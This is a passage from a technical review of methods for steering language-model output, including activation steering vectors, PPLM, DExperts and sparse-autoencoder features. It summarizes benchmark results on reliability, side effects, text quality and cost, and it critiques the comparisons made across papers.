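| Sentence vectors | Search for a vector that reproduces the sentence | Usually a middle layer, at the first or every position | Before generation |
| Activation addition | Difference between two prompts | One layer, first few positions | None |
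| Contrastive activation addition | Average difference over many answer pairs | One layer, every position after the prompt | None |
| Inference-time intervention | Difference between averages for true and false answers | Selected attention heads, every position | Only to train the classifiers |
| Representation engineering | Several, including differences between averages | Varies | For some techniques |

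### What descends from what

Dathathri and colleagues trace PPLM to Plug & Play Generative Networks, a 2017 method for generating images that also followed a classifier's gradient through a model's internal representation. They mention sentence autoencoders only as related work on a different task. They call an earlier paper by Subramani and others "tangential", although it is closer to later steering vectors than PPLM is. That 2019 paper showed that a pretrained language model, of an older type than the transformer, could be steered to reproduce arbitrary sentences.

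The 2022 paper draws on both autoencoder research and work on editing pretrained models. Subramani and colleagues present their method as an alternative to training an encoder and a separate component that changes the style. They say they chose to work with hidden activations because several earlier methods had succeeded, including PPLM and offset-based style transfer in autoencoders.

Turner and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with the term "steering vector" and call PPLM "an early antecedent". They also cite word-embedding arithmetic, and image models in which adding a vector makes a face smile. Konen and colleagues say they extend both the 2022 paper and activation addition. Contrastive activation addition is also closely connected to activation addition, since Turner is one of its authors.

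Turner and colleagues report that inference-time intervention arose independently, so at least two groups arrived at adding differences between activations to steer a language model, and it is misleading to trace the whole field to a single source. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) leaves out this important detail and gives a simpler history, in which Subramani and colleagues discovered steering vectors, Turner and colleagues formalized them and Zou's group scaled up the approach. Turner and colleagues also write that representation engineering came after their own work, but this doesn't by itself show that their work influenced it.

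Other methods in this report resemble activation steering but are not its documented ancestors. DExperts subtracts one model's logits from another's, which looks like subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". But Subramani and colleagues cite DExperts as a different approach, and Turner and colleagues treat decoding methods as a separate, competing category. The autoencoder's learned prior has no counterpart in activation steering, but the practice of adding an offset between two groups of examples carried over.

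Researchers stopped training an encoder because the language model's own activations already represented the text. They also stopped computing gradients during generation, and activation addition used none at all. Finally, they obtained vectors by contrasting prompts or answers, whereas Subramani and colleagues had needed a separate search for each labelled sentence.

PPLM recalculates its edit for every token and limits how far the output can move from the original distribution. A fixed steering vector does neither. It changes the activations by the same amount even when the text already has the attribute, and only the control strength limits how much it degrades the text.

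### Weight changes and activation edits as one family

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat steering vectors and fine-tuning as versions of the same operation. Many steps inside a transformer multiply an activation h by a matrix W and add a bias vector b. An intervention changes the result to

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ are control strengths. Fine-tuning the layer changes both W and b. LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, restricts ΔW to the product BA of two narrow matrices. A steering vector leaves W alone and changes only b. The last column assumes activations of 4,096 numbers and a width of 8 for LoRA's matrices.

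| Intervention | Change to the activation | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | m(ΔW h + Δb) | 16.8 million |
| LoRA | m BA h | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | m Δb | 4,096 |

The three are not interchangeable, because the first two changes depend on h and so vary with the context, while the steering vector's change is constant. LM-Steer multiplies the final activation by a matrix, so its change also varies with the context, which makes it closer to LoRA than to a steering vector in this respect. Adding a steering vector is exactly equivalent to changing a bias only if the vector is added at every position. Activation addition acts only on the first few positions, and PPLM calculates a new edit for each token, so neither is equivalent to a fixed change in the model's parameters.

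To compare the interventions, Xu and colleagues use pairs of answers to the same question, one with the attribute and one with its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility measures how likely it is to give either one. Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.02 to 0.03 and P₋ from 0.06 to 0.01. Preference rises from −1.10 to 1.10, while utility falls from −2.44 to −3.18. Utility is a rather narrow measure, because a good answer in different words lowers it.

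All three kinds of intervention produced similar curves on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Preference rose in proportion to strength at first, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased in either direction.

Xu and colleagues explain this with the idea that ordinary text keeps a layer's activations within a limited region, which they call a manifold. The later layers have learned to process activations from that region and become less reliable further away. For positive strengths, they describe the loss of reliability by

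D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p)

and model the two measures as

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + k

utility = β′D(m) + k′

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation comes closest to the region, L and p determine how quickly reliability falls, and the remaining symbols are constants. With m₀ = 0, L = 25, p = ½, α = 1, β′ = 4 and the other constants set to zero, strengths of 1, 5 and 20 give preference values of 0.98, 3.54 and 4.85 and utility values of 3.92, 2.83 and 0.97. Raising the strength from 5 to 20 adds little preference and removes most of the remaining utility.

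In most cases, these formulas explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in the measured curves. That is good evidence for the shape of the trade-off but much weaker evidence for its cause. Negative strengths have their own values of m₀, L and p, so the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters. A formula this flexible could fit many smooth curves just as well, even if there were no manifold.

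Xu and colleagues used the analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT. It keeps both answers in a pair probable, which protects utility, and adds a penalty when preference falls below a set margin. They tested it on ten concepts from AxBench, a collection of steering tasks. A judge model scored the concept, the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2. For Gemma, the harmonic means of these scores were 1.62 with fine-tuning of one layer, 1.64 with LoRA and 1.65 with a steering vector. For attributes of this kind, the vector did as well as interventions with many more trainable parameters.

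How the vector was obtained made a larger difference. A vector calculated as a difference between averages, without training, scored 1.06. On a two-choice personality test, it raised Gemma's accuracy only from 50 to 53 per cent, while trained vectors reached 97 to 99 per cent.

Xu and colleagues trained a single vector for the attribute itself, across many examples. Konen and colleagues, who found that recorded activations worked better than trained vectors, had trained each vector to reproduce one sentence and relied on the average to represent the style. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Gradients still seem useful for finding a steering vector, even though generation no longer requires them.

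## How reliable steering vectors are

A steering vector that makes a behaviour more likely on average may do nothing for some prompts and make the behaviour less likely for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measures how often this happens and looks for properties of the activations that predict it.

### How often steering backfires

Braun applied contrastive activation addition to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The test covered 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, each with its own set of two-choice questions. For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The effect on a question is the change in

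m = z(matching answer) − z(opposite answer)

where z is the logit of the answer token. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer against the opposite one by 2.7. A decrease means that steering backfired.

Steering backfired on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 per cent for one behaviour to 50 per cent for another. These figures include every decrease in m, however small, so they don't mean that a third of the answers changed for the worse. For the six behaviours that responded best, m rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, which multiplies the odds by 8 to 23.

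The thesis extends earlier work by Tan and others, who found the same problem and traced part of it to the answer tokens. Models tend to favour one letter, or "Yes" over "No", even when the training examples are balanced. Tan's group also found that behaviours hard to steer in Llama 2 tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model, so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

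### Warning signs in the activations

A steering vector is the average of many activation differences, one for each pair of answers. Braun used cosine similarity to measure how closely each difference matches the steering vector's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Suppose two pairs of answers for one behaviour give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. For another behaviour, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). These are just as long, but their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each. The average is shorter and less similar to the differences because most of each difference is in the second coordinate, where the two cancel out.

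Behaviours with higher average similarity had larger effects and fewer reversals. The cancellation also shortens the steering vector. If all the differences are equally long, the ratio of their length to the steering vector's length is 1 divided by the average cosine similarity. In Braun's data this ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable, which suggests average similarities of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even when steering works well, a typical difference is about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

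The other warning sign is overlap. Braun projected the activations for matching and opposite answers onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and many activations for the opposite answer lie among those for the matching one. A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

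Collecting more examples would probably not help much, because for most behaviours a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500.

### Whether a concept is one direction

Adding the same vector to every activation assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Braun concludes that this holds well enough for some behaviours, while others need an edit that depends on the activation. Alternatively, the direction may be right but each question may need a different strength. Braun argues against this because the distance between the two answers' activations varies little, and by about the same amount for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. This evidence is indirect, since that distance doesn't determine how much steering is needed to change the model's choice.

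A further experiment varied the training prompts in seven ways, for instance by adding an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average and mostly succeeded or failed on the same behaviours. This suggests that steering does not depend on finding a single true direction for each behaviour.

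The same experiment shows that raising agreement among the training examples does not make steering reliable. With an instruction in the prompt, the differences agreed so closely that, for most behaviours, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the final vector. But between 29 and 43 per cent of test questions still moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt. A shared instruction probably shifts all the activations in a similar way, whether or not that shift has much to do with the behaviour. Agreement is still useful for comparing behaviours under one type of prompt.

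Braun also trained linear classifiers to separate the two groups of activations. In the example shown of a hard-to-steer behaviour, the classifiers gave directions along which the groups overlapped little or not at all. Separating the training data in this way is very weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour along a line that simple averages miss. There were only 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of so few points in so many dimensions.

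### Steering summaries

Two-choice questions can show whether steering makes an answer more likely, but not whether the model still writes well. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Each vector came from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability.

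The table shows average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and a lower readability score means simpler language. The prompts asked for more or less of each attribute.

| Attribute | Vector, strength −2 | Prompt for less | Neutral prompt | Prompt for more | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
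| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1 the vectors did about as much as a prompt, and at strength 2 they had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment. For readability, however, doubling the strength made the summaries less simple on average and much more uneven, with the standard deviation rising from 2.8 to 5.7.

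Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength was high enough to damage the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxic language. The toxicity vector also made summaries written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more negative, but the sentiment vector did not make them more toxic. This makes sense because insults are nearly always negative, while most negative text contains no insults.

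Summary quality fell substantially in all the models at steering strengths above 2 or below −2. The summaries first included made-up facts that suited the attribute. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, presumably because it is hard to make a sad story cheerful without changing what happened. With even stronger steering, the summaries repeated words associated with the attribute. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries deteriorated.

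Prompting had almost no effect on text quality, and in larger models it controlled the attributes about as well as steering did. Combining the two gave the strongest control and, at moderate steering strengths, the best balance between control and quality. A developer who can write the prompt for a large model therefore has little reason to use a steering vector alone.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much wider range of concepts. They intervened at two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 concepts described in ordinary language, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples that contained the concept, and the trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half with it and half without.

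In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. Wu and colleagues used five of them to choose the control strength and the other five to score it. A judge model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it fit the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Most methods that edit activations did much worse, including the plain difference between averages. The exception was ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, which was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it.

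The ranking was different when the task was to detect a concept in existing text, where the difference between averages was among the best methods. A direction that works well for detecting a concept may therefore not work well for introducing it.

### Styles, new tasks and several vectors at once

A personalized writing assistant would have to control many attributes, often together. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences and tested them on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. They tried each setting on only five questions, and some of the chosen vectors still produced incoherent text or had hardly any effect.

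In both models, the ten most effective vectors included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis and formal or informal tone. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for styles that are common in the models' own writing and affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector has the same strength at every word.

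The vectors came from short questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. When Subbiah and colleagues used them for summaries and emails, many became less effective, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models, but the style of a tweet became more pronounced. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the short questions and the writing tasks had different judge models and scales.

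They then tried five ways of applying two vectors at once. The table shows how far the average expression of the two styles fell below the level each reached alone, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Way of combining | Qwen, expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
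| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, and only the equal-length averages kept the text coherent. With four vectors on the writing tasks, the text from most methods no longer showed the styles.

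Some of that decline follows from the formula for the equal-length average, which changes the activation to

h + α (1/n) Σ_j v_j / ‖v_j‖

The total strength α is split equally among the n vectors, so each gets α/n. Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the vectors' average length, so two vectors each act at roughly their original length and four at half of it. For single vectors, they had searched strengths from the original length up to five times that. They point out that α probably needs to rise with the number of vectors, which would mean tuning it again for each combination.

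### Side effects on other behaviours

A vector can also change behaviour that no one meant to control. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After steering a model on one kind of behaviour, such as hallucination or social bias, they measured all the others, using 18 datasets in total. With y for the score before steering and y′ for the score after it, both between 0 and 1, they define

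effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

If steering raises a target score from 0.8 to 0.9, its effectiveness is 0.5, because it closes half the gap to the maximum score of 1. If three other scores change by 0, 0.02 and −0.10, the entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, about 0.06. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, so entanglement measures how much other behaviour changes but not whether it gets worse.

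The results depended on the combination of model, method and behaviour. Two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50 per cent on questions that models tend to answer with invented facts, but no method had much effect on Gemma or Qwen for the same questions. Four of the five methods made Gemma worse on average across the benchmark's two kinds of hallucination. Steering against bias closed less than a fifth of the remaining gap, perhaps because the models already scored well.

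Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 0.02. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 0.10 in Llama and about 0.05 in the other two models. The direction of change was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Llama agree more with right-leaning statements and Gemma more with left-leaning ones, with shifts of up to 25 and 28 per cent. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes when it is meant to change something else.

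### Why strong steering damages text

According to Xu and colleagues, strong steering reduces utility because it pushes activations out of the region that ordinary text occupies. The exponent p in their reliability factor D(m) also determines how preference changes at high strengths. Preference levels off at p = ½, the value used in the earlier example, but eventually falls at higher values. The table repeats that example with p = 1.

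| Strength | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.24 |

Steering with the vector becomes counterproductive beyond a strength of 5. Braun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in summaries. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but had fallen again at 5, when the text broke down.

The proposed cause is untested, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the activations had moved from their usual region. They also assume that the steering direction itself has almost no effect on utility, and therefore that any loss of utility comes from leaving that region.

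The steering direction itself may also cause unwanted changes. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition could explain this. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.3, 0.95). Adding (2, 0) to strengthen the first also raises the projection onto the second by 0.6, even if the new activation is ordinary.

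The benchmark's main results fit this account better. Siu and colleagues discarded every setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1, and still found clear side effects. Activations far outside the normal range seem unlikely to explain all of these. But Siu and colleagues present superposition only as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

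The reversals in Braun's thesis occurred at moderate strength and depended on the question, so neither explanation fully accounts for them. The more likely cause is that one direction doesn't suit every input.

### Rotating activations and varying the strength

One remedy for strong edits is to rotate the activation towards the steering vector instead of adding the vector, so that its length stays the same. For a rotation by an angle θ,

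h′ = ‖h‖ (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · û)

where ĥ is the activation's own direction and û is the part of the steering direction perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. Take an activation of (0, 10) and a steering direction of (1, 0). Adding 10 times this direction gives (10, 10), which has a length of 14.1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1), with the original length of 10.

Rotation helps indirectly, by keeping a strong edit from reducing the influence of later layers. Most current language models rescale activations before each layer's computations, so the next layer would receive the same input whether or not the edit changed the activation's length. But each layer then adds its result to the unscaled activation, and a result of a given size has less influence on a longer vector. Rotation can still produce an unusual activation, and it doesn't help when the steering direction is wrong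 for the input.

Another remedy varies the strength from token to token. Wu and colleagues mention an edit that sets the activation's component along the steering direction to a chosen value. A one-sided version raises the component only if it is too low:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction with length 1 and τ is the target for a token's component along it. If two tokens have components of 1 and 5, adding a fixed 3 raises them to 4 and 8. With τ = 4, the first rises to 4 and the second stays at 5. Heyman and Vandeputte observed that prompts affect some tokens strongly and others barely at all, which also supports varying the strength. Xu and colleagues studied only strengths set in advance, so their curves may not apply to methods that adjust the strength for each token.

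Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, a simpler form of adaptation that checks each prompt once and applies the vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored example vector. They compared it with unconditional steering without the limit on changes to ordinary predictions. Removing that limit had often more than doubled entanglement. Conditional steering reduced the side effects and was usually the most effective setting against hallucination. It did worse on bias because the test questions were so similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration that the condition couldn't tell them apart.

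### Better training and sparse features

Training the vector differently can also improve the balance between control and quality. Xu and colleagues' objective, SPLIT, minimizes

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the answers with the attribute and its opposite. The last term is zero once the preference, ℓ₋ − ℓ₊, reaches the margin θ, so there is no reward for pushing it ever higher.

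SPLIT was compared with ordinary training on example answers and with RePS, an earlier objective based on preferences between answers. The scores, out of 2, are harmonic means on ten AxBench concepts.

| Model and intervention | Ordinary training | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer's weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
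| Qwen 2.5 7B, steering vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one layer's weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

RePS was slightly ahead in two of the six comparisons and almost level in two more, although Xu and colleagues describe their improvement over it as consistent. Both objectives beat ordinary training every time, which suggests that contrasting the two answers matters more than the exact form of the penalty.

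Sparse autoencoders are another way to find steering directions. Unlike the sentence autoencoders described earlier, they encode a single hidden activation, representing it as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training the dictionary requires no labelled examples. Each feature has its own direction, which a user can add like a steering vector. If each feature stood for only one concept, adding its direction should cause fewer side effects.

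In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features steered less well than the difference between averages, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the features' labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the test underestimated the features. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, steering came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect poor selection and labelling as well as the features themselves. But this procedure requires supervision, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

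The features can also help to design an ordinary steering vector. In a method by Chalnev and others, which Braun describes, a linear model first learns to predict how strongly each feature will respond to a given vector:

ŷ = sM + b

Here s is the steering vector, ŷ lists the predicted responses, and M and b are learned. The method uses M to build a vector that activates the wanted feature and disturbs the others as little as possible. This addresses entanglement directly, but the result is still one fixed vector, so it would not remove the reversals that arise when different inputs need different directions.

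## Decoding and latent-space methods tested on equal terms

Researchers who introduce a control method usually choose the prompts, classifier and control strengths used to compare it with older methods. These choices vary between papers and can favour the new method, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz addressed this by running 12 systems on the same prompts and scoring their texts in the same way.

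### How the comparison worked

To choose the systems, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, in September 2023. They found 110 papers that proposed a new control method, of which 44 dealt with sentiment, topic or required keywords. Only ten systems had both code and trained models available, and two of those used topic labels that didn't match the others'. They added two widely used systems from outside the archive and two prompted chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

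Each system wrote one text per attribute value, such as positive or negative, for each of 7,231 opening texts from four collections. With three random seeds, each system produced about 43,000 texts for sentiment alone, so random error is small and differences in set-up matter more. The 5,000 neutral prompts from the DExperts paper make up 69 per cent of the openings, so they dominate the averages.

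The sentiment and topic scores are averages over three classifiers. A system that ignored the requests would score about 50 per cent for sentiment and 25 per cent for topic. The four topics were world news, sport, business, and science and technology.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity (sentiment) | Seconds per text (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 92.6% | 84.3% | 75 | 0.35 |
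| DisCup | 91.5% | – | 118 | 0.50 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 99 | 2.84 |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 47 | 1.91 |
| Llama 2, with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% | 1,481 | 2.41 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1,911 | 1.37 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 30 | 37.42 |
| Falcon, with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% | 4,326 | 3.20 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 17 | 22.80 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | 129 | 14.69 |
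| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 65 | 0.19 |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% | – | – |

PriorControl (called Prior CTG in the study) works in a latent space, while GeDi and DExperts adjust next-token scores with small guide models. BOLT revises whole drafts, and PPLM edits hidden activations. DisCup trains soft prompts using a classifier, CAT-PAW varies the control strength by position, and CTRL is trained from scratch to follow labels at the start of the text.

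The top three systems for sentiment are too close to rank. GeDi scored 95.0 and 97.6 per cent on two of the classifiers, ahead of PriorControl, but only 81.0 on the third. That classifier comes from the PriorControl paper, and in a check on labelled Yelp reviews it correctly classified only 73 per cent of the positive ones. When Lorandi and Belz took the majority vote of the three classifiers instead of the average, GeDi led by 97.4 per cent to 92.4.

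The topic scores are less comparable than they look because PPLM and CAT-PAW have no settings for sport, business or world news. The study's list of matching labels covers only science and technology for these two systems, and that was generally the easiest topic. GeDi and PriorControl did well on all four topics.

### Original and repeated results

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers' on the same prompts.

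| System and attribute | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| PriorControl, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| PriorControl, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31, and five of the eight scores fell. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published results may seriously misrepresent what the systems can do.

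Much of this conclusion depends on the DExperts result, which probably reflects a mistake in the set-up. The settings listed for DExperts include a control strength of α = 0, at which the two guides have no effect on the base model's output. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. They had also selected these 5,000 prompts so that GPT-2 Large would continue them positively about half the time. If the re-test used the listed settings, it measured plain GPT-2 Large, which would explain the result of 50.5 per cent.

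Human judgements also suggest that DExperts works. When systems had to continue positive prompts with negative text, Liu and colleagues' judges preferred DExperts' output to that of GPT-2 and three other systems in 62 to 78 per cent of comparisons.

Without the DExperts pair, the correlation rises to 0.74, and the average score is 80.3 per cent in the re-test against 78.8 in the original papers. Seven pairs are still very few, and six of them use the same 35 prompts. The gaps for BOLT and CAT-PAW remain large, though CAT-PAW's improvement on topic may come partly from the restriction to science and technology.

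### Two attributes and four keywords

Controlling sentiment and topic together was much harder. In the table, a text counts as correct on both only if most of the classifiers accept its sentiment and its topic.

| System | Both correct | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 53.9% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | 51.9% | 59.7% | 86.6% |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 48.4% | 87.6% | 55.7% |
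| Llama 2, with examples | 39.3% | 77.5% | 48.7% |
| Falcon, instruction only | 29.3% | 67.9% | 40.7% |
| Falcon, with examples | 24.6% | 63.7% | 37.9% |
| Multi CTG | 12.5% | 50.1% | 24.9% |

The paper's discussion describes PPLM as the best system here, but PriorControl did better in the paper's own figures. PPLM again had an easier set of topics.

The share of texts with both attributes is close to the product of the two separate rates. For PriorControl, 0.855 × 0.649 is 0.555, and the measured share was 0.539. Within a set of texts, success on one attribute was therefore nearly independent of success on the other. The interference appears in the separate rates. By majority vote, PriorControl's topic score was 82.7 per cent when only a topic was requested and 18 points lower when a sentiment was requested too.

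Multi CTG, which combines a learned vector for each attribute into one prefix, scored almost exactly at chance: one half for sentiment, one quarter for topic and one eighth for both. A weak but working method would be unlikely to match chance so closely on all three. The requests probably never took effect, so this score is no better evidence about the method than the one for DExperts.

In the keyword test, each text had to contain four given words, such as "microscope", "mass", "mineral" and "scientist".

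| System | At least one keyword | All four | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 289 |
| Llama 2, instruction only | 89.8% | 27.6% | 2.01 |
| Falcon, with examples | 77.1% | 27.0% | 3.13 |
| Falcon, instruction only | 63.6% | 28.8% | 1.46 |
| Llama 2, with examples | 62.5% | 17.7% | 2.38 |

C BART, a model fine-tuned for this task, inserts and replaces words around the required ones. BOLT included about 65 per cent of the keywords, compared with 99.2 per cent in its own paper's test with four or five words. Part of the gap may come from having to fit specialized vocabulary into text that also continued an unrelated opening. BOLT was so slow that Lorandi and Belz ran its keyword test on only the 35 prompts from the PPLM paper.

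### Prompted models then and now

For sentiment, Llama 2 with a plain instruction came within two points of the best system and beat four of the specialized ones. Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialized techniques "consistently" outperform general-purpose language models is therefore too strong for sentiment.

The chat model did much worse on topic, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The topic labels come from AG News, a collection of news articles, and all three topic classifiers were trained on it. A prompt that asks for a text with a "World" topic doesn't tell the chat model that the label means international news.

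Adding two examples to the prompt lowered the sentiment and topic scores of both chat models. For Llama 2, the prompt's format may have caused the drop. The prompt printed in the paper has a marker that closes the user's turn after each example answer, but Llama 2's format requires a marker that opens a new turn there.

Both chat models date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current models. An and colleagues tested GeDi and DExperts on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, but used versions without instruction tuning. They probably also used small samples. All eight accuracy figures for the two methods on reading level and politeness are whole multiples of 1/77, which suggests 77 texts per test. With so few texts, an accuracy of 69 per cent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

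In AxBench and the 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, prompting outperformed most activation edits on instruction-tuned models. A current chat model would therefore probably do better than Llama 2 did here, but those comparisons don't show how it would rank against GeDi or PriorControl.

### What the methods cost

PPLM took about a hundred times as long as PriorControl to generate each sentiment text. The study's times are only roughly comparable because the systems used different base models and the length limits ranged from 20 tokens for DExperts to 256 for CTRL. The chat models also ran on a faster processor.

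Liu and colleagues' timings are easier to compare because every method steered GPT-2 Large on the same kind of processor and generated at most 20 tokens. The table gives them as multiples of unsteered generation time. The figures for LM-Steer and MuCoLa come from the LM-Steer paper.

| Method | Time relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 1.2 |
| DExperts, small guides | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 2.9 |
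| DExperts, large guides | 3.6 |
| MuCoLa | 24 |
| PPLM | 270 |

The full toxicity test required 250,000 continuations per method. PPLM, at 25 seconds per continuation, would have taken 73 days on one processor, compared with about a day for DExperts with large guides.

DExperts has to train its guides first. For toxicity, training the two large guides took about 16 hours in total. DExperts generates text faster than PPLM, so it makes up this time after some 2,300 continuations, ignoring the time needed to train PPLM's small classifier. For sentiment, where the training set was much smaller, training the guides took just over six minutes, which DExperts makes up after 16 continuations. PPLM's shorter training time is therefore an advantage only for attributes that someone needs a handful of times.

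Memory use depends mostly on the base model. In Lorandi and Belz's set-up, PPLM needed 1.5 gigabytes, PriorControl needed 6.6, and DExperts and GeDi each needed a little over 9 because they also load guide models. Llama 2 needed 138 gigabytes. A user who already runs a large chat model needs no extra memory to prompt it, whereas adding GeDi to such a model would require a guide with a matching tokenizer.

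### When the judge resembles the guide

A method can learn to score well on a particular classifier without giving the text the intended attribute. The risk is greatest when the classifier that scores the text is also the one that steers the model, or was trained on the same data as that one.

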